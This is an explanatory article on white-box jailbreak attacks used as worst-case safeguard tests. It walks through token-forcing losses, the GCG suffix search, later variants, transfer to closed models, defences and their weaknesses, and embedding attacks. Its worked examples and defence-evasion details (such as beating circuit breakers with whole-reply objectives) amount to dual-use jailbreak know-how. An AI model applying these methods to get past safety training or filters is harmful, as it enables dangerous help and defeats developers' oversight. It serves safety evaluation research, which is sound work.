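# Gradient-based and latent-space attacks as worst-case tests of AI model safeguards

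## What a safeguard test is and what access to the weights adds

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, try to stop them from helping people do serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Anything meant to prevent such help is a safeguard. One common safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and another is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. A safeguard test is a deliberate attempt to get the harmful help anyway. The developer, a government institute or an outside researcher may run the test to learn how a safeguard fails before someone with worse intentions does.

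Testers look for worst-case behaviour, the most harmful behaviour that any input within the stated limits could produce from the system. Averages are of limited use for this, because a model that refuses 99 harmful requests out of 100 may still answer the last one, and may answer all 100 if somebody adds the right words. The worst case depends on the limits, so a test that allows only typed messages has a different worst case from a test that allows changes to the model itself. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a system fail, are central to evaluation because they probe this worst case.

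Much of this work is prompt-based red-teaming. Testers write messages, read the replies, and revise the messages until one, called a jailbreak, gets past the safeguards. Some jailbreaks put the request in a language that is rare in the training data, and others split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions one crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. This kind of red-teaming only requires sending messages and reading replies. Tests that require more access all act on some point between the message and the reply.

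### From text to the next token

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A table inside the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the rest of the model works only on these embeddings.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. An attention block gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current token's numbers. A feed-forward block then computes something from the updated numbers and adds that as well. The list of numbers that a token has at a given layer is its activation. After the last layer,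 one more table converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation. In a line:

text → tokens → embeddings → activations at layer 1 → … → activations at the last layer → scores → probabilities → next token

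With x for a token's activation, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) condenses a layer into two equations:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the activations before it)

new x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The feed-forward block is also called the MLP. Suppose the text is "The sky is", activations have only two numbers, and the model has a single layer. The token "is" enters as (0.2, 1.0). Attention adds (0.5, −0.3) to give (0.7, 0.7), and the feed-forward block adds (0.3, 0.3) to give (1.0, 1.0). Suppose the last table turns this into scores of 2 for "blue", 1 for "clear" and −1 for "green". Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Real models do the same with much longer activations and larger vocabularies.

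The model's weights are the numbers in the tables and in the attention and feed-forward blocks. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs, whereas activations change with every input.

### Losses and gradients

A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from a target. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target token. In the toy example, the target "blue" has a loss of 0.35 and the target "green" has a loss of 3.35. The target doesn't have to be true or desirable, so the same formula can be used to train models or to attack them.

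A gradient is the direction and rate at which a loss changes when the numbers it depends on change slightly. The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so one can take a gradient with respect to either. For example, a model could have one weight, w = 2, and one input number, x = 0.5. If the score for "blue" is w × x = 1 and the only other token scores 0, the probability of "blue" is 73% and the loss is 0.313.

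- The gradient with respect to the weight is −0.13. Raising w from 2 to 2.1 lowers the loss by about 0.013.
- The gradient with respect to the input is −0.54. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by about 0.05.

Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, over many examples, to change the model. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and follow the gradient with respect to the input to change the input. Researchers who study how models work also use the input gradient to measure how sensitive a prediction is to each token, as Ferrando and colleagues describe. Computing either gradient directly requires the weights, because the calculation runs backwards through every layer. Attackers who use text face a further difficulty because words, unlike embeddings, can't be changed by small amounts.

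### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training changes the weights. In its simplest form the developer collects pairs of a prompt x and an ideal reply y. Most pairs are ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and some are harmful requests with refusals. The developer then adjusts the weights, written θ, to lower the loss that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out:

L(θ) = −(average over all pairs of) Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

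Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token of the ideal reply, given the prompt and the earlier part of that reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues for the rule of thumb that when refusals make up about 5% of the pairs, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That is an average over a set of prompts, and it doesn't show how hard it would be to deliberately find the ones that get unsafe responses.

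Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which graders score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changed what the graders reward. Their older method taught a model to either comply or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. They found this brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model refused a question that was worded suspiciously but fully answered a neutral version asking for the same information. The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward, h × s. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might get h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative might get h =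 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6.

A safeguard trained into a model is stored in its weights, not written as an explicit rule in code. Training makes the opening words of a refusal probable after certain requests, and a different input or a different set of weights can make them improbable again. How the model computes its refusals depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three fairly small open models. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small targeted edits. No method met all three criteria, and they warn against treating current training as a solved defence.

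A filter leaves the model itself unchanged. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes input classifiers, which screen what users send, from output classifiers, which screen what the model produces. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built both kinds at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their output classifier scores the reply token by token and can cut it off midway. In their automated evaluation, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from the training data, compared with 14% without filters. The filters also increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic was testing its own defence, and the jailbreak results were graded automatically.

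Sharma and colleagues also paid people to break an earlier version. One report at first looked like a full success, but the result came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the reply. Examining the model's weights could not have revealed this fault.

The episode illustrates Bengio and colleagues' distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other components. A test may target either one. If an attack makes the model alone comply with a harmful request, its refusal training has failed, but the filters around it may still stop the reply from reaching a user.

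### Levels of access

What a tester can try depends on what the developer allows the tester to reach. Casper and colleagues borrow their terms from software testing:

- Black-box access: the tester can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the tester also gets limited internal information, such as input embeddings, some activations, or the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens.
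- White-box access: the tester can use the weights, activations and gradients, and can modify the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

They add "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any such computation on the developer's servers but not copy the weights, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and internal test results. Someone with black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and often cannot tell which of the two blocked a request.

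Other writers define these access levels differently. Casper and colleagues, for example, place fine-tuning under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box and reserve the white-box label for fine-tuning with a loss function of the tester's choosing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents after the fact, differs even more. It defines grey-box access as access to a deployed product's logs and prompts, with no view of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from the label "grey-box access" in a test report unless the report also lists what the testers could do.

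### Models behind an interface and models in other hands

When a company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only through an app or a programming interface, attackers can send inputs and read replies. The company filters every exchange, can watch for suspicious accounts, and can update the model for everyone when it finds a weakness. A tester with white-box access can do things the public cannot, so a successful attack on the activations, for example, does not directly show what an ordinary user could do. Its value as evidence depends on how well it predicts failures that some text input could also cause.

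Once a model's weights leave the company's control, anyone who holds them can compute the same gradients as a white-box tester, edit the same activations, and run the model without a filter. Some developers publish their weights, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model, and thieves or careless insiders may leak others. Bengio and colleagues stress that release is irreversible, because a hosting site can take a file down but cannot recall the copies. Testers who change the weights or activations of such a model are therefore doing what an attacker could do. Even so, the survey of model documentation in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of open models generally do not report tampering evaluations.

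Fine-tuning services give customers an intermediate level of access. The company keeps the weights, but customers send training examples and get access to an altered model. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. The company can still screen the examples and keep its filters running, which it cannot do for weights that somebody has downloaded.

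Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore still face attacks developed with full access to another company's weights.

### The claim and four families of attack

Testers ask for a model's weights because, as Casper and colleagues argue, people who can use its internals can run stronger tests than people who can only prompt it. Four families of attack use this access, and they differ in where they intervene between the input text and the reply, or in the kind of change they make.

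An adversarial suffix is an optimised string that the tester adds to the end of a request to change the model's response. An embedding attack optimises the vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings, and these vectors need not correspond to any text. A latent perturbation is a change to the activations at one or more layers, either optimised or chosen by the tester. Refusal-direction ablation takes a direction in activation space along which refused requests differ from answered ones, and removes each activation's component along that direction. Like fine-tuning, latent perturbation and refusal-direction ablation are tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights instead of its input text.

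## Optimising adversarial suffixes with gradients

An adversarial suffix is usually a run of word fragments and punctuation that looks like noise. To find one, a tester needs a loss that measures how far the model is from complying, and a way to lower that loss by changing the suffix.

### The token-forcing loss

Most later work starts from the method of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They considered using a complete harmful answer as the target and decided against it. A request has many possible answers, the tester would have to pick one that the model may find unlikely, and the resulting suffix would fit a single request. They chose to target only the opening of the reply, a short phrase that agrees to help and restates the request. The loss is the negative log probability of that opening:

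L(suffix) = −Σ log p(y_i | request, suffix, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the chosen opening. This formula is called the token-forcing loss. Developers use the same formula for refusal training, but the attacker lowers it by changing the suffix. If the opening has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and then the second 0.8, the whole opening has a probability of 0.4 and the loss is 0.92.

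A model forced to begin its reply by agreeing tends to go on to comply, because it chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own reply so far. In training text, replies that begin by agreeing usually go on to help. Refusal training mostly works by making the first words of a refusal probable, so it has less influence once the reply has begun in some other way. Zou and colleagues describe the effect as putting the model into a "mode" in which it produces the requested content. They included the restated request in the opening because a suffix could get a single agreeing word without getting any harmful help, for example by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

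### Why text cannot slide along a gradient

Attacks on image classifiers can follow the gradient directly, since a pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51, and thousands of such changes add up. Each position in a text holds one token from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "cap". If an attacker moves a token's embedding slightly along the gradient, the result almost never matches any token's embedding.

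An attacker cannot try every possible suffix. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even if the attacker changes only one token in a suffix of that length, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps.

The gradient can still help identify which swaps to try. A one-hot vector represents the token in each slot as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The token's embedding is then the sum of the rows of the embedding table, weighted by this vector. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to every entry, including those for tokens that are not in the text. A strongly negative gradient marks a token that might lower the loss if it replaced the current one.

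### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

Zou and colleagues call their search Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It begins with a placeholder suffix and repeats five operations:

1. Run the model on the request, the current suffix and the target opening, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot list of every suffix slot.
2. For each slot, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients.
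3. Draw 512 candidate suffixes at random. Each one copies the current suffix but replaces one slot with a token from that slot's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix, and go back to the start.

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then chooses the one with the lowest exact loss. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way but tried swaps at only one preselected position per step. Both methods evaluated the same number of candidates, but on a test that required Llama-2-7B-Chat to output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded for 3% of the strings and GCG for 57%.

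An invented example shows why the exact losses matter. A model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "now", "please" and "blue", and each token's embedding has two numbers, x and y. The request is fixed, the suffix is a single token, currently "now", and the target is a reply that opens with "blue". The rest of the model uses the suffix token's embedding to give "blue" a score of 1.5x − 0.5y², and it gives the other two tokens a score of 0.

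With "now" in the slot, x and y are both 0 and all three scores are equal, so "blue" has a probability of one third and the loss is 1.10. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (−1, 0), so a small increase in x lowers the loss by the same amount, while a small change in y has no effect. The dot product of this gradient with each token's embedding gives the one-hot gradient, which is 0 for "now", −0.6 for "please" and −0.9 for "blue".

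| Token in the slot | Embedding (x, y) | Loss predicted by the gradient | True loss | Probability that the reply opens with "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | (0, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 33% |
| please | (0.6, 0) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 55% |
| blue | (0.9, 2) | 0.20 | 1.58 | 21% |

The gradient ranks "blue" as the best swap, but that swap raises the loss. The gradient measures the slope at "now", where y has no effect. "Blue" is far from "now" in the y direction, so the −0.5y² term outweighs the gain from x. GCG computes the true loss for both swaps and keeps "please".

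### What the search costs

The published setting uses a 20-token suffix and tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, so one suffix takes 500 gradient computations and 500 × 512 = 256,000 exact loss evaluations. The shortlists hold 256 swaps for each of the 20 tokens, or 5,120 in total, and each step tries at most a tenth of them. Without the gradient, testing every single-token swap on Llama 2 would take 640,000 evaluations per step and 320 million for the run.

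Optimising a separate suffix for each of 100 requests takes 25.6 million evaluations, or 256,000 per suffix. A tester can instead optimise one suffix for many requests by minimising the sum of their losses. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. This takes at most 6.4 million evaluations (25 × 256,000), and the tester can reuse the suffix on new requests without further optimisation.

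### The original results

In 2023 Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models with 7 billion weights each, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their best-known success rates, 100% on Vicuna and 88% on Llama-2, come from optimising one suffix per model on 25 harmful requests and testing it on the same 25. On 100 requests not used in the search, the same suffixes succeeded 98% and 84% of the time. Optimising a new suffix for each request gave rates of 99% and 56%.

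Surprisingly, a suffix tuned to one request did worse on Llama 2 than a suffix tuned to 25, possibly because summing gradients over many requests cancels some of the misleading ones. The results on held-out requests were more important because they showed that a string found using a few requests could prevent most refusals in a model that its developer had trained to refuse.

### Where the search goes wrong

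A low loss does not guarantee that the model complies. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a GCG suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, but the model produced the opening and then completed the reply harmlessly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, describe two common forms of this failure, in which the model gives the opening and then either refuses or writes something that only resembles what the attacker asked for. The loss covers only the opening, so a better search for suffixes cannot fix this.

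*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful when the reply contains none of about thirty stock refusal phrases. This crude test counts a reply as a success even if it agrees to the request and then offers nothing useful, which is one reason a later section covers judges in detail.

The search can also stall at a local minimum, a suffix that no single swap improves. The toy search has already reached one at "please". The reply opens with "blue" only 55% of the time with that suffix, but swapping it for either "now" or "blue" raises the loss. In a longer suffix, changing two tokens together may lower the loss even when changing either one alone raises it, but GCG changes only one token per step. GCG can partly avoid getting stuck because it adopts the best candidate in each batch even when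 that candidate is worse than the current suffix. Geisler and colleagues point out that its loss can therefore rise from one step to the next.

An adversarial suffix can also stop working when its tokens are converted to text. The search works on tokens, but a chatbot user types characters, which the model's software splits into tokens again. If the suffix contains the neighbouring tokens "un" and "do", the text reads "undo", which may be a single token in the vocabulary. The model then receives an input that the search never evaluated, and the loss may rise again. Testers can guard against this by converting each candidate to text and back, and discarding any that change. A tester who feeds tokens straight into the model will not see the problem, and may record a success that nobody could reproduce by typing.

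### What later work changed

Later researchers have changed nearly every part of GCG, from how it ranks swaps to the loss it uses. The variants described here were designed by people; the section on skill and computing power covers attack algorithms written by AI agents.

Xu and colleagues trace part of GCG's inefficiency to the flaw in candidate selection shown in the toy example. The one-hot gradient combines how well a swap points along the direction that lowers the loss with how far it moves the embedding, so a distant token can rank high even when it is poorly aligned with that direction. Their method, TAO-Attack, first ranks tokens by direction alone, using the cosine between the swap and the downhill direction. In the toy example the cosine is 1 for "please" and 0.41 for "blue", which reverses their order. The method then favours larger steps, but only among the well-aligned tokens.

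TAO-Attack also changes the loss, first penalising refusals that follow the target opening. Once the model's reply begins much like the target, it penalises the model's current unhelpful continuation, to push the search towards a different one. Xu and colleagues report 100% success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 54% for GCG. An earlier variant, I-GCG, which varies the target phrase and can change several tokens at once, also reached 100% in their comparison, so success rates on this model can no longer distinguish the strongest methods. Another variant, MAC, adds momentum, so each step also uses gradients from earlier steps and one misleading gradient matters less. Momentum alone raised the rate only from 54% to 56%.

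Continuous relaxations instead let each slot hold a blend of tokens during the search, then force a choice of one token at the end. Blends have smooth gradients, but the final choice can undo the search's gains. In the toy example, the best blend is about 89% "please" and 11% "blue", with a loss of 0.584. No single token does that well, and rounding to the nearest one raises the loss back to 0.595. With 20 slots and thousands of tokens, the gap can be far larger. Zou and colleagues tried two early relaxation methods, and neither produced an exact match with any target string.

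Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, narrow the gap by sharpening the blends during the search, so that each slot is almost a single token before the final rounding. They report that their version, Soft-GCG, ran 33 times faster than GCG and succeeded more often. An earlier relaxation method, projected gradient descent, had mixed results against GCG. Geisler and colleagues ran it with the usual token-forcing loss, and it succeeded on 57% of requests against Llama 3 8B, compared with 35% for GCG, but on only 17% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 32%.

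**Objectives that score the whole reply.** Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with the model's own replies. During the search, they generate replies to the current suffix, and a judge model scores each one for harmfulness between 0 and 1. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average score of the others, so replies that score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3. The search makes replies with positive weights more likely and replies with negative weights less likely. This is the REINFORCE technique from reinforcement learning, used here to change the prompt instead of the model.

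On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The GCG version used the same judge for the search and the final score, so a suffix could gain by exploiting that judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues inspected random examples and saw no systematic problem. Their relaxation version, which used a different judge during the search, also improved, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B.

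One of their ablations, experiments that switch off one component at a time, helps show how much the gradient contributes. They drew swaps at random, without the gradient, and used the new objective only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin on Llama 3 8B. The gradient did help, since random swaps came last whenever the rule for choosing among swaps stayed the same. But the choice of objective made more difference than the gradient did.

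GCG can optimise tokens placed before the request as well as after it, and *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested both positions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prefix succeeded on 60% of requests and the suffix on 45%. On Mistral-7B, the suffix succeeded on 94% and the prefix on 71%. Trying each prefix optimised for Vicuna in both positions raised the share of requests on which at least one worked from 83% to 99%. A test that fixes the position can therefore understate how often the attack works, by an amount that varies from model to model.

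The token-forcing loss depends only on the model's output. Cakar and colleagues instead use a loss that reduces the part of the model's activations along the refusal direction, which a later section explains. They tried versions ranging from a single layer and token to every layer and token, and the widest version worked best. They take this as a sign that the model's safety training is spread across the whole computation. They tested this loss only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for 200 steps. When they compared models of different sizes, the larger ones resisted their attacks within their computing budget.

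**Learned suffix generators.** Each GCG run starts from scratch, so some researchers train a small model on successful suffixes to generate more. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained such a generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three small open models. It produces suffixes for a request in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for the strongest earlier generator. They also prove that the generator's average success rate can differ from that of its training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two suffix distributions, which measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.1, for example, limits the difference to 10 percentage points.

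Their headline results are attack success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, two closed OpenAI models. They count a request as broken if any one of several sampled suffixes works, so a single suffix may succeed far less often. For example, if each suffix had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 20 would work 64% of the time. This measure suits an attacker who can try repeatedly without being blocked, but it overstates the danger from one who can't.

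Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, skip the backward computation that produces the gradient and instead fit a linear formula that predicts it from activations the model has already computed. In attacks on the embeddings of Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but attempts per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5, so successes per second rose by 532%. GCG would gain much less from this, because it computes only one gradient for every 512 exact evaluations.

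The success rates in these papers can't be used to rank the attacks. Four of the papers report results for ordinary GCG, with a separate suffix for each request, on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. The success rates were 56% (Zou and colleagues), 54% (Xu and colleagues), 40% (Eddoubi and colleagues) and 32% (Geisler and colleagues). They differ because the papers used different requests and judges, and perhaps also because of chance. A gain of a few points over a baseline from another paper therefore means little, and comparisons within a paper are safer.

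### Whether suffixes transfer to closed models

GCG needs a model's weights, so it cannot run directly against a model behind an interface, but Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on open models can also work on commercial ones. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna alone or on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then added them to requests to commercial models. When a request counted as broken if at least one suffix worked, the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% for Anthropic's Claude 1 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without any suffix, the rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4. A single short suffix reached at most 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

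There were early signs that these figures might not hold in general. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggested as a reason for the high rates on OpenAI's models. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation, then fell while the loss on the open models flattened out. The later steps were overfitting the suffix to those models.

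Later measurements of attack success are lower for most targets. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a newer attack built for transfer to optimise suffixes on three open models, then tried them on three closed ones. Success rates ranged from 1% to 22%, with the highest on Gemini-2.0-Flash and none above 14% on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4.1-Mini.

Transfer among open models depends heavily on the target. In Eddoubi and colleagues' experiments, strings optimised on other models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna but on only 0% or 1% of requests to Llama 2, even when success in either position counted. Rajput and Subramanyam, who allowed many tries per request, reached 45% on GPT-4o, which is much higher than Du and colleagues' rates.

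The 2023 claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. A suffix found on open models can work on a closed one, and an attacker who can send many suffixes will sometimes succeed. But a low transfer rate is weak evidence of what an attacker with the closed model's weights could do. The closed models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier. A suffix sent to a commercial product also has to get past the company's filters, which an attacker working on an open model cannot optimise against directly.

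### Defences aimed at suffixes

An obvious defence is to detect these odd strings. A perplexity filter runs a language model over the incoming text and blocks text to which the model assigns too low a probability. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each token. If each token of an ordinary sentence has a probability of about 1/20, the perplexity is about 20, while a string of unrelated fragments might score in the thousands. In Du and colleagues' comparison, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9% on Vicuna-13B and from 28% to 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

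The same filter had no effect on AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. AutoDAN's success rates were 61% on Qwen, 29% on Llama 3 and 49% on Vicuna, with or without the filter. Perplexity filters stop only high-perplexity strings, so testing them with GCG alone will make them look much stronger than they are.

The SmoothLLM defence exploits the fragility of optimised strings. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and combines the model's replies. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 71% to 2%, but an attack based on random search still succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 77% without the defence. The extra runs added an average of 39 seconds per request in Du and colleagues' set-up.

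Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. Circuit breakers, a prominent defence, retrain a model to disrupt its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence, GCG with the token-forcing loss succeeded on 2% of requests, which a developer could have reported as near-immunity. The rate was this low because the attack optimised for an opening to the reply that the defence made useless. Geisler and colleagues reached 23% against the same model with their whole-reply objective. When they started the search from harmful replies already obtained from the undefended model, they reached 50%, although only on the subset of requests where they had such replies.

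Du and colleagues' own defence, TrapSuffix, fine-tunes the model so that following the gradient of the token-forcing loss leads an attacker to harmless replies. It uses 100 rare tokens as traps and trains on pairs of otherwise similar suffixes, with and without a trap. The training makes the loss lower for the suffix with the trap, makes trap tokens rank first in the gradient, and teaches the model to answer harmlessly, without refusing, when a trap is present. Attacks that stop searching when refusal phrases disappear therefore count these harmless replies as successes. Every success that AutoDAN recorded on Qwen and Llama 3 was false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna.

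Du and colleagues' abstract puts the average attack success rate "below 0.01%", but their results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. The 1% also depends on a generous definition, because they count a successful attack as defended if somebody could trace it, and a single trap token in the prompt is enough to meet their threshold. Attackers obtained harmful replies 124 times, and 109 of those counted as traced. With three models, five attacks and 100 requests, that is 124 successes in about 1,500 attempts, or roughly 8%, which is still far below the 53% they measured without a defence. The attack built for transfer produced 91 of the 124 successes. It succeeded in about 30% of its attempts, and all 91 successes counted as defended. Tracing may help a company that sees its users' prompts, but it does not protect a model that people run on their own machines.

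They also tested attackers who knew about the traps. GCG found no successful suffix on Qwen-2.5-7B even when it avoided every trap token, and running it for 4,000 steps didn't help. These tests are small, however. The test of attackers who avoided the traps used 25 requests. In a separate experiment with 25 requests, GCG succeeded on only four (16%) with no defence, so a fall to zero is weak evidence of strong resistance. Both tests also kept GCG's original loss, which is what the defence manipulates.

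Deliberately planting misleading optima resembles gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients uninformative but leaves the model vulnerable, so a failed gradient search is weak evidence that no working suffix exists. An adaptive attack on TrapSuffix would replace the token-forcing loss with a score of the model's actual replies, as Geisler and colleagues did against circuit breakers. Du and colleagues do not report such an attack.

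## Attacks on embeddings and hidden activations

Most of the work in a suffix attack arises because each position in the text must hold a whole token. A tester who runs the model on their own computer can instead replace a token's embedding with any list of numbers, or pause the computation at some layer, change the activations and let it continue. Embeddings and activations can change by tiny amounts, so the tester can follow the gradient directly.

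### Projected gradient descent

Embedding attacks and most latent perturbations use the same procedure, projected gradient descent. Write h for the embeddings or activations that the tester wants to change, and δ (delta) for the numbers added to them. The tester picks a target reply, often a short opening that agrees to help, and uses the token-forcing loss again:

L(δ) = −log p(target | h + δ)

The tester also sets a limit ε (epsilon) on the length of δ. The length, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Starting from δ = 0, the procedure repeats three operations:

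1. Run the model with h + δ in place of h, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
2. Move δ a step against the gradient.
3. If ‖δ‖ is now greater than ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖. This is the projection, which shortens δ to the limit and keeps its direction.

The toy model from the GCG example, in which "blue" scores 1.5x − 0.5y² and the other two tokens score 0, can illustrate two steps. The slot now starts at the embedding of "blue", (0.9, 2), and the target is again a reply that opens with "blue". The limit is 1, and each step is half the gradient. The first gradient is (−1.19, 1.59), so the loss falls if x rises and y falls.

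| | Change δ | Length of δ | Embedding (x, y) | Loss | Probability that the reply opens with "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.9, 2) | 1.58 | 21% |
| After step 1 | (0.59, −0.79) | 0.99 | (1.49, 1.21) | 0.36 | 69% |
| After step 2, before projection | (0.82, −0.98) | 1.28 | (1.72, 1.02) | 0.23 | 80% |
| After step 2, projected | (0.64, −0.76) | 1 | (1.54, 1.24) | 0.35 | 70% |

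The best token GCG found for this slot was "please", which reached 55%. Two gradient steps on the embedding reach 70% at (1.54, 1.24), but no token has that embedding. The nearest token is "blue", where the search began, and a user who typed it would get 21% again.

A small step in embedding space stays where the gradient is still roughly accurate, so it usually lowers the loss without the need to compare candidates, as a token swap requires. One backward pass also gives the gradient for every coordinate of every embedding under attack, so the attack can update them all at once. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024), the attack needed nine steps on average to make an open model produce the target opening. The published setting for GCG, a token-swap attack, allows 256,000 loss evaluations for a single suffix.

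### How large a change to allow

Attacks on images usually limit the size of the change so that a person would hardly notice it. This standard doesn't work for embeddings, because people don't see them and their numbers have no natural unit. A limit on an embedding attack only makes sense when compared with the distances between the embeddings of real tokens.

In the toy vocabulary, "now" and "please" are 0.6 apart, and "blue" is more than 2 away from both. An attacker who starts at "now" cannot reach any other token with a limit of 0.3, and can reach "please" but not "blue" with a limit of 1. With a limit of 3, the attacker can reach every token, along with many points that no text produces. A success rate "at ε = 1" could therefore describe an attack weaker than changing one word or one stronger than any text, so a useful test report includes the typical distance between neighbouring tokens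 in that model. It also includes whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt, because moving 20 tokens by 1 each moves the whole prompt by about 4.5.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rough theoretical argument that a model which keeps its behaviour under every small enough change to its embedding weights should also keep it under equivalent changes to the input. This implies that the model should be robust within some radius of each embedding. Swapping one token for another can move the embedding outside this radius, where the argument no longer applies.

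Choosing a limit on perturbation size is even harder for hidden layers than for embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that each number in an activation may have its own typical range, so the same change can be large for one and trivial for another. They tried a distance measure that corrects for this but saw no clear difference in results. They also kept every perturbed number between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch, to reduce the risk of pushing the model into states it never uses. They still found the size of a latent perturbation hard to interpret and could not find a principled way to choose it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose their limits by trying several.

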